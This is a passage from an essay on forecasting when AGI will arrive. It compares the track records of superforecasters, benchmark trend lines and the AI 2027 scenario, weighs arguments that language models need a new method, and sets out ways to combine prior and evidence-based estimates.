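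The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They expected the compute needed for a given image-recognition result to halve every 1.6 years, while she had assumed that the compute needed for a transformative model would take at least two years to halve. Later estimates of the halving time for language models are closer to eight months.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090 instead of 2050, and about a 35% chance of it by 2070. When asked directly for the chance by 2070, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as world output exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in a single year. Their median answer for the chance of such growth by 2100 was 3%, which should have been at least as high as their answer for 2070. The contradiction is small, but it suggests that a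 difference such as that between 3% and 6% means little in these answers.

### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had started a smaller contest a year earlier. In August 2021 he used the forecasting platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on one of them, MATH, was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

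Google's model Minerva scored the 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the error therefore depended on when one model was released, but the forecasters were also wrong about later years. They had expected a score of about 52% in 2025, which Minerva almost reached three years early. The Samotsvety team had given only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above Minerva's. However, scores on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate tampering were slightly below the forecast.

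In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports the second round, for which he had published his own forecasts and reasoning. Both results were well within what he expected, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his distribution and MMLU at the 66th. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. His ranking of the two tournament groups was provisional because they had made forecasts for 2024, which he could compare only with Metaculus's 2024 forecasts at the time. The tournament's later scoring also placed the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters.

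Steinhardt had reasoned from the details of how language models work. For MATH, he listed improvements that developers might make, such as larger models and more training on mathematical text, and estimated how many points each would add. He thought a gain of about 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, though he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. For MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters' median was 72.5% when he calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give a higher score, 74.2%.

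This is a success for architecture-specific reasoning, but it covers only two benchmarks and one year. The superforecasters' worst mistake also came partly from inattention. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, apparently because they hadn't noticed Minerva.

### Hiding recent results from a trend line

A trend line can be tested without any forecasters. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 language models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted a curve to the oldest group to predict benchmark scores in the next, then used the two oldest groups to predict the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and six methods, measuring the error only for models that were the best of their time.

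Two of the methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the score. The measure was either an Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or a single number that summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks.

The most accurate method used release date to predict the summary number, then used that number to predict the score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when the Elo rating replaced the summary number. Methods that started from training compute had typical errors of between 10.5 and nearly 20 points, depending on how they got from compute to the score. Release date probably did better because it reflects everything that developers improve over time, including algorithms, whereas compute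 is only one cause of improvement. A forecaster who uses release dates still assumes that language models will keep improving, but doesn't have to assume a particular cause.

Some of these predictions reached only two months ahead. The forecast that Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025 for January 2026 is a harder test. It can be compared with a survey that the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, opened around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the survey's 421 respondents.

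| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with 1 as the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
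| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

Both sets of forecasts were a little too high on software and much too low on computer security. They differed most on RE-Bench, where the survey was almost exactly right and the trend line predicted less than a quarter of the actual gain. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because they had fitted the line mostly to models from before reasoning models, and little effort had gone into getting good RE-Bench results from those models. They expected AI to reach the level of human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date was close to the start of that interval.

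The change of method made the trend too pessimistic here, because developers added reasoning to language models while the older sources of progress continued. People usually worry that such a change will make a trend too optimistic.

#### The trend in time horizons

Time horizons allow a similar rough test. The leading horizon was nearly five hours in December 2025. It would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026 at the pace since 2019, or about 29 hours at the faster pace since 2023. It reached about 40 hours. The projection from the long-run trend was therefore too low by a factor of 2.5 and the one from the recent trend by a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. METR also moved to a harder set of tasks between those dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which describes a similar check on older and newer models, cautions that such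 a check can show how an earlier trend tracked later benchmark results but can't validate the future path.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposed an alternative to the exponential trend, in which ordinary training and reasoning each produce a burst of progress that later levels off. Its curve fitted past horizons better than METR's exponential did, though it had more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier. The two curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, after which the paper's curve grew more slowly. The November horizon was above both curves and further from the paper's, which counts against its model unless developers have made another advance on the scale of reasoning models.

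However, four months is a short time for telling the curves apart. METR explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the early part of a curve that will level off looks much like an exponential, and that until the levelling starts, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether it will happen.

### How fast the errors grow

Tests on language models cover a few years at most. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied longer trends in the cost of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each technology, they took past years as starting points and extended the average rate of change over the previous five years, producing more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

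In the simplest version of their model, costs follow a steady trend with a random shock each year, and the shocks are permanent. The typical error then grows with the number of years ahead, $\tau$, like this:

$$\text{typical error} \propto \sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of years of past changes used to measure the trend. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from a small error in the measured rate, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation. With five years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error five times as large as a forecast for next year. The real errors grew about this fast, but they were larger at every distance because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

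Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for the forecasts to be too optimistic or too pessimistic up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had less data. Trends sometimes broke, and the forecast errors include those cases. Trends in very different technologies have thus tended to continue, which is a technology-agnostic reason to take an architecture-specific trend seriously.

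But the sample makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. The researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would fail to improve.

The formula can also be used to estimate how uncertain a date for AI should be. For the fastest-improving technologies, such as computer memory and DNA sequencing, progress in a typical year differed from the average by 50% to 100%. If time horizons behave similarly, a forecast based on seven years of data for a date four years away would be uncertain by roughly one to two and a half years in each direction. The choice of target length adds much more uncertainty.

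### Revenue, risk and the grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Digest survey also asked about AI's effects outside benchmarks, and those forecasts were worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of \$16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was \$30.4 billion. The survey had given an out-of-date starting figure of \$4.7 billion; the true figure was about \$6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have taken \$6.4 billion to only about \$19 billion.

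Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The errors on revenue and weapons are notable because the respondents were not sceptics. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

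*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In early 2026 its team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure averages over categories such as compute, benchmarks and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which had kept closer to schedule. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions held up better. For example, AI agents that could book a trip or order food appeared in 2025 but struggled to find many users, as the scenario had described. The team graded its own work, but it published every prediction with its result.

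In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the timetable to match the slower pace would put that period between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The team's own forecasts had moved later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

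By November 2026 the team had moved sharply the other way, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. A year of progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was therefore a poor guide to the next year. The grading was still useful for showing which predictions were late and by how much, but dividing the remaining wait by 0.65 assumed that progress would continue at the same pace.

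### Why a change of opinion is weaker evidence

Survey forecasts have moved in the same direction as most of these surprises. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

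Superforecasters seem to have shortened their timelines as well. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, a panel of superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. If the panel gave AGI more than about a 26% chance of arriving this century, its implied chance of AGI by 2047 was higher than the 13% the earlier group gave for 2070. Part of the change comes from a different definition of AGI. The 2022 question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, while the 2026 definition covers mainly non-physical work. The two groups may also have contained different people.

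None of these changes shows that the new dates are right. Forecasts of when AI would reach gold-medal level at the olympiad could be checked against the event itself, but a shift in a survey's median shows only that researchers have changed their minds, often because of the same model releases that a trend line already includes. The median date in a survey of computer scientists in 1984 might well have moved earlier too, after the success of expert systems.

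A long series of changes would be more informative than a single one. People with well-calibrated beliefs can't expect to revise them in a particular direction. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance today, and expects to give it 30% after next year's news, should say 30% now. If the dates in surveys kept moving earlier, that would suggest researchers react too slowly and that their current dates are still too late. One move between two rounds is not enough to show this. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts also moved later before they moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

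### Which arguments did better

Forecasters who looked closely at language models or extrapolated the models' recent progress predicted benchmark scores one to three years ahead better than those who expected modest change, though their forecasts still tended to be too low. This supports architecture-specific arguments, but nobody sorted the tournament's forecasts by the kind of argument behind them, and some of the pessimists' errors came from old data. Even people who expected rapid progress were often far off about money and other effects in the world, and the one detailed scenario predicted faster change in its first year than occurred.

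The technology-agnostic arguments about AGI itself have hardly been tested, because they don't predict benchmark scores. Davidson's method with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave a 98% chance that AGI would not arrive between 2021 and 2026. A forecaster who in 2020 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in those years gave an 80% chance that it would not, so the outcome favours Davidson's number by only 1.2 to one.

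Forecasters who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later have also predicted benchmark scores with similar accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how closely the two are related. Similarly, short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risks.

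Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is closer to what is in dispute. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the AI specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, so even the 2030 scores may do little to settle whose long-range forecasts to trust.

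## Judging whether a new method is needed, and how long it would take

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about whether language models lack something essential. A forecaster can turn that disagreement into two estimates by asking how likely developers are to reach AGI by improving current methods step by step, and how long AGI would take if they can't. Many sceptical arguments address only the first estimate.

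### What counts as a new method

Reasoning models are a borderline case of a new method. They are still language models, but developers added a stage of training and increased the computation used for each answer.

A practical test is whether the change forced forecasters to discard the trend they were extrapolating. Forecasters who relied on scaling laws in 2023 mostly had to, because the scaling-law formula covers only the earlier stage of training. Time horizons kept growing at least as fast as before, so forecasters who relied on them could keep using that trend.

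How "current methods" is defined affects both whether a new method seems necessary and how long it would take to develop. If the term means language models, there is a fair chance that they won't be enough, but the replacement could be another neural network that today's companies could develop quickly. If it means deep learning as a whole, current methods are more likely to be enough, but any replacement would have to be much less familiar. A forecast should use the same definition for both estimates. It shouldn't, for example, treat reasoning models as a routine improvement when judging whether current methods suffice, and as a new method when estimating how often new ones arrive. Below, "current methods" means language models, including any stages of training that developers add to them.

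### The case that something is missing

Yann LeCun said in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he considers language models a dead end. According to *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, he said in Seoul in October that language models do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

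In late November he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to *Training AI on Text Alone Will Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (2026), on the Chinese news site Sina. He has long supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second. The total is about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

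Although the calculation gives good reason to think that text leaves a lot out, it is only weak evidence that AGI needs what is missing. People blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and are no less intelligent. Developers also train many models on images and video. LeCun's examples count most against forecasts whose definition of AGI includes physical work, since AI could do virtually any cognitive task without being able to drive.

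#### Continual learning

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack real continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. A language model normally keeps the same parameters after training, so it starts each new conversation without remembering what a user explained in the last one. Developers partly make up for this by letting models keep notes and consider more text at once.

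Byrnes argues that notes can't replace learning. Someone studying linear algebra struggles with matrices at first, but her brain changes until they are familiar, and only then can she understand the ideas that build on them. A model with fixed parameters has to work out the whole subject again for every token it writes, in the limited number of steps its layers allow. He suggests training a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model could not build on what the textbooks teach, but nobody has run the experiment.

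Byrnes's critics reply that a model can write a clear explanation of one concept and use it to work out the next, so its reasoning isn't limited to a single pass through the layers. They also doubt that automating AI research requires so much new learning, since models have already learned the relevant statistics and computer science. The second reply seems stronger, because it holds even if Byrnes is right about the limits of notes. AI that speeds up research could then help find a way for later systems to learn continually.

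Byrnes does not conclude that AGI is far off. In 2025 his median guess was only somewhat later than 2032.

#### The survey of AI researchers

The figure that sceptics cite most comes from AAAI (2025), a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In its survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered every current approach and asked only about scaling up, though people often treat the result as a verdict on language models. A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI through both better training and more computation could have answered "unlikely". The 76% is also a share of respondents, not the probability that AGI needs a new method.

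Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably comes from well under 475 people.

The survey also shows support for a view associated with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, who expects AGI to combine deep learning with other methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules and logic. But a language model that uses a proof checker already combines deep learning with a symbolic technique, and adding the checker didn't require replacing the model. If AGI needs only additions of this kind, they may cause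 little delay.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computation and cost very roughly \$100 to \$1,000. The model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it.

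The following month, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) judges that leading AI systems are now better than people at solving open mathematical problems.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already worked out. The models were not mainly searching for counterexamples either, since Leech and colleagues put those at only 21% of OpenAI's results.

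The results also undermine an argument that LeCun made in lectures from 2023. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $(1-e)^n$. With one error per thousand steps, a 10,000-step argument would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts. But a model that notices an error can retry the step. If a checker catches every mistake, each step takes barely more than one attempt on average, and a long proof is no more likely to contain an error than a short one. The Riemann proof runs to millions of lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. LeCun's formula still applies to long tasks in which mistakes can't be detected.

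#### Marcus's objections to the Riemann proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says AI couldn't have found it alone. Alpöge guided the work, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Marcus doubts the approach will transfer to fields without such resources, and compares it to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but was of little use for anything else.

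He is right that this proof needed a skilled mathematician. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But guidance isn't always necessary. OpenAI says that almost all of its 372 results came from one AI agent working from one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

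Marcus also writes that, as far as he has heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge's account suggests otherwise. An older proof of a related result depends on multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of known operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain so long that Alpöge expected it to astonish other mathematicians. This is a new use of existing concepts, which is more than rearranging them but less than inventing a new field.

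The proof's length is a poor guide to its quality. Marcus calls 250,000 pages "hardly elegant", but Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to read comfortably.

The comparison with Deep Blue seems the weakest of Marcus's points. IBM built Deep Blue only for chess, whereas the models that now solve open problems belong to the same families that write software and answer legal questions. His point about checking is much stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes nearly the same distinction, expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But Marcus thinks formal checking is hard to achieve outside mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks AI research itself is testable enough to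 qualify.

AI research is probably somewhere in between. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change makes a training run faster, but may need an enormous run to learn whether a new kind of network is better at large scale. It is even harder to test a researcher's judgment about which question to study.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications of OpenAI's results, though he had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas. A lack of applications is relevant to when AI will transform the economy, but not to whether language models can reason.

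#### How far to update

The mathematical results provide little evidence about continual learning. OpenAI's model spent hours on each problem, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Both efforts drew on mathematics the models had already learned, whereas Byrnes's objection is about building a new body of knowledge over years. The results don't refute LeCun's claims about the physical world either, though his explanation that mathematics is unusually predictable would be more persuasive if he had named in advance which problems models would remain unable to solve.

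The results surprised forecasters. A week before the announcement, they forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and in July they had forecast one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than their forecasts suggested.

How far a forecaster should update depends on how much more likely the results were if language models can reach AGI than if they can't, not just on how surprising they were. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, so his view also allows for success there. If the results were two or three times as likely if language models suffice, a forecaster who started at 50% should move to 67–75%, and one who started at 20% should move to 33–43%. These ratios are guesses, but they would have to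 be much larger to justify near-certainty. Performance on unfamiliar jobs that take months to learn and have no automatic check would be better evidence.

### Lindy's law and the next method

Suppose language models are not enough. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses Lindy's law to argue that the wait for something better could still be short. If the last advance of the required size came $a$ years ago, then:

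$$P(\text{new advance within } s \text{ years}) = \frac{s}{a+s}$$

Like the seventy-year argument, the formula assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval. Here the interval runs from the last advance to the next. If $a$ years have passed since the last advance, the next is more than $s$ years away only if those $a$ years are less than $a/(a+s)$ of the interval, which has probability $a/(a+s)$.

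Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so the formula gives a 25% chance ($3/12$) of an equally important advance within three years, a 50% chance within nine, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within sixteen. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new method should still give AGI a substantial chance of arriving around 2030.

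#### The choice of milestone

The formula is technology-agnostic, but a forecaster has to decide which past advance to count from. Alexander lists several, all of which led to today's language models.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on people's ratings (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
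| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The chance of a large enough change within five years ranges from 8% to 71%, depending on how big a change AGI needs. The changes of 2022 and 2024, which Demski relied on in his debate with Benson-Tilsen, are too small if AGI requires replacing language models. The transformer is a reasonable comparison for someone who agrees with LeCun, who thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models. One of the last two rows is the better comparison for someone who thinks deep learning itself is the problem.

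Alexander considers the law a useful upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. His list of advances gives reason to doubt this. In 1970, three years after the advance he dates to 1967, the law would have given a 77% chance of another by 1980, but the next one on his list came in 2010. The law gives its shortest waits soon after an advance, when people are also most excited about AI and most likely to apply the law.

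#### One advance may not be enough

The next big advance may also not supply what is missing. A method that made training ten times cheaper could be as important as the transformer and still leave continual learning unsolved. If each advance has an even chance of supplying the missing piece, the chance of getting it within nine years falls from 50% to a little over 25%. It stays above 25% because a second advance could come in the same period.

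If AGI needs two particular advances that arrive independently, the chance of having both within nine years is $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%. The three-year chance falls to about 6%, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 22. The chance of having both by a given date would be lower if researchers couldn't start on one until they had found the other, and higher if the same money and tools sped up both.

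Anyone using Lindy's law therefore needs a view about what is missing. LeCun and Byrnes each emphasize one broad ability, though each might require several discoveries. Without such a view, a 50% chance within nine years is better treated as an optimistic estimate than a neutral one.

### From an idea to a working system

Alexander counts five years from the transformer's invention to ChatGPT, its first big commercial success. If a new method also takes five years to develop, only discoveries in the next four years can lead to AGI within nine. The formula then gives a 31% chance of AGI within nine years, instead of 50%, and a median wait of 14 years. With a two-year delay, the chance would be 44% and the median wait 11 years.

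Byrnes thinks people overestimate how long a new method would take to reach AGI. A sceptic had considered it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied that in 2018 there was little more than a paper or two on today's kind of language model, and the best AI couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, language models were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. He suggested starting from about even odds that a new method would take seven years or less.

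The sceptic answered that language models had progressed quickly in those seven years but had not become AGI, so they can't be an example of a method that did. If they eventually become AGI, they will have taken longer than seven years, and if they never do, their rise doesn't show how long a successful method would take. The length of the delay also depends on the starting point chosen, since researchers worked out the basic mathematics for training deep networks around 1970, more than forty years before such networks took over image recognition.

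This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that seven years is extremely unlikely. There are no completed cases, so the evidence supports a wide range of delays and doesn't establish a shortest or longest one with confidence.

Byrnes also objects to counting from a method's conception, because researchers may already have been developing the right one in obscurity for years. He guesses that AGI could follow within two years of a new method becoming obviously more impressive than current language models. If he is right about that research, a forecaster shouldn't add the full Lindy wait to the full delay, because some of the work would already be done.

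### Whether today's data centres and AI researchers would help

Alexander expects the delay to be shorter next time because most of the five years after the transformer went into scaling up. GPT-4 took about a million times as much training compute as GPT-1. A company that trusted a new method could try it at a similar scale almost immediately, using the chips it already has.

Existing chips and software would help some new methods more than others. Another neural network trained by gradient descent could use the same chips and much of the same software. A million times as many chips would not make a robot learn a million times faster if it had to learn by handling real objects, unless a simulation was realistic enough to replace them. General tools for managing data and large computations would help in either case. Developers would still have to find the right data and settings for the new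 method, and they spent part of the five years after 2017 doing this for transformers.

The growth in the number of researchers may also matter less than Alexander suggests. He argues that companies won't risk pursuing new methods while language models keep improving. If so, most of the additional researchers are working on language models, and the search for a replacement has grown more slowly than the field. He expects that if progress stopped, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had until one worked. That is plausible if a good proposal exists, but nobody can know this in advance. Neural networks were already available when expert systems lost favour in the late 1980s, but they took more than twenty years to succeed on a large scale, partly for lack of data and computing power. Both shortages would be much less serious today.

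AI systems that do research could shorten the wait further, because they can write code and run experiments for a new method as well as an old one. If this work takes 60% of the time needed to develop a method, and AI makes it ten times faster without speeding up the rest (choosing ideas and interpreting results), the whole process becomes only about 2.2 times as fast. If AI doubled the pace of the search itself, the Lindy formula would give a 40% chance within three years and 67% within nine, instead of 25% and 50%.

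These gains are least certain if a new method is needed. If language models fall short because they can't develop new concepts or learn from long experience, they may be worst at the part of the research that matters most. But the results in mathematics show that language models can find surprising ideas when they can test those ideas, and researchers can test many new learning algorithms on small problems. Small tests can mislead, though. Transformers, for example, do worse than older networks at small scales. A moderate speed-up therefore seems more likely than no help or a new method within months.

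## Combining the estimates

A forecaster who uses both kinds of argument ends up with several probabilities for the same event. For AGI by the end of 2036, Davidson's method gives 2.6%, while an analysis that accounts for recent progress might give 70%. The overall estimate could be 20%, 36% or 56%, depending on how these two figures are combined.

The three main ways to combine the estimates are to average the final probabilities, to start from the technology-agnostic estimate and update it on evidence about current AI, and to split the forecast by whether current methods are enough to produce transformative AI.

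### Averaging the final probabilities

Averaging is right when the estimates come from rival models, only one of which can be correct, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Each weight $w_i$ is then the probability that the assumptions of model $i$ hold:

$$P(\text{AGI}) = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{model } i)$$

Epoch AI used this formula in its review of timeline models. Eight staff members weighted five models, on average giving 50% to Cotra's model, 28% to Davidson's and the rest to the other three. The result was a 27% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 and a median of 2089. But the staff disagreed widely about the weights; one person gave Cotra's model 83% and another 14%. Applied to the probabilities listed in the review for each model, the first person's weights give a chance of about 41% by 2050 and the second's about 16%.

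The formula also doesn't quite fit these models, because they aren't all mutually exclusive. Davidson's is a prior, so it could be sound even if Cotra's were exactly right. Giving it a 28% weight after studying how AI works amounts to assuming a 28% chance that everything learned from that study is worthless. That much doubt may be reasonable, but a forecaster should choose it deliberately.

### Updating a prior

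Davidson suggests treating his estimate as a starting point and asking whether the remaining evidence points higher or lower. Bayes' rule does this with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI by 2036})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no AGI by 2036})}$$

A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose the chance of having AI as good as today's by now is 50% if AGI will arrive by 2036, but only 10% if it won't. Today's AI is then five times as likely in the first case, so the odds of AGI by 2036 become 5 to 37, or 12%. If the 10% is lowered to 2%, the odds become 25 to 37, or 40%.

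Nobody can observe those other histories, so the choice between one in ten and one in fifty is close to a guess. Updating on the whole state of AI at once works poorly. It works better for a specific piece of news, such as the mathematical results of 2026, because a forecaster can at least ask what each side expected beforehand.

Updating separately on time horizons, benchmark scores and freelance projects would repeat the mistake of counting surveys and markets as independent evidence, since the same models produced all three gains. Multiplying the odds by five once raises a 2.6% probability to 12%, but doing it three times raises it to 77%. The right figure is presumably in between, since good results on paid work add some evidence beyond good results on tests.

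### Splitting by whether current methods suffice

The third procedure uses the chance $p$ that current methods suffice, the chance $a$ of arrival by the target date if they do, and the chance $b$ if they don't.

$$P(\text{AGI}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Weighting the two cases is appropriate when people mainly disagree about $p$ and different arguments apply in each case. Both conditions hold for AGI. The weights are real probabilities because the two cases can't both be true. Extrapolations of time horizons or compute help to estimate $a$, and technology-agnostic arguments help to estimate $b$, so the two kinds of argument address different questions.

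Ben Snodin, a self-described non-expert, spent about 40 hours on the forecast in *My attempt to think about AI timelines*, which splits the question into two cases and then averages the result with other forecasts. He gave a 30% chance that neural networks will "basically work" and used a version of Cotra's model for that case. For the other 70%, he relied on gut feeling and put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 15%. He gave this analysis 20% of the weight in his final forecast and gave the other 80% to an average of other people's forecasts and Davidson's method. The result was about a 5% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. He called the 20–80 weighting "pretty arbitrary" and listed it among the choices that affected his result most.

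Snodin's forecast depended at least as much on another input, a 57% chance that AGI would change the world less than the industrial revolution did. Before some later adjustments, his own analysis therefore could not put transformative AI above 43% for any year. One commenter found the 57% very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. Snodin replied that he had defined AGI weakly, as AI that can do "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks, and that he would lower the 57% under a stronger definition. The weak definition had made his forecast of transformative AI more sceptical than he may have intended.

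### A worked example: AGI by 2036

The inputs below are illustrative. "Current methods" again means language models, with whatever stages of training developers add.

- **60% that current methods suffice.** This is a judgement, and people who know the field well would give anything from under 10% to over 90%.
- **85% for arrival by 2036 if they do.** Even at the slower pace since 2019, time horizons would reach ten working years by about 2031. That leaves five years to close the gap between tests and real work, and a 15% chance that this isn't enough or that money or electric power runs short.
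- **47% for arrival by 2036 if they don't.** This allows two years to build a working system, which leaves eight years to find the new method. Counting from the transformer, nine years ago, Lindy's law gives $8/17$.

The total is $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.47$, or 70%.

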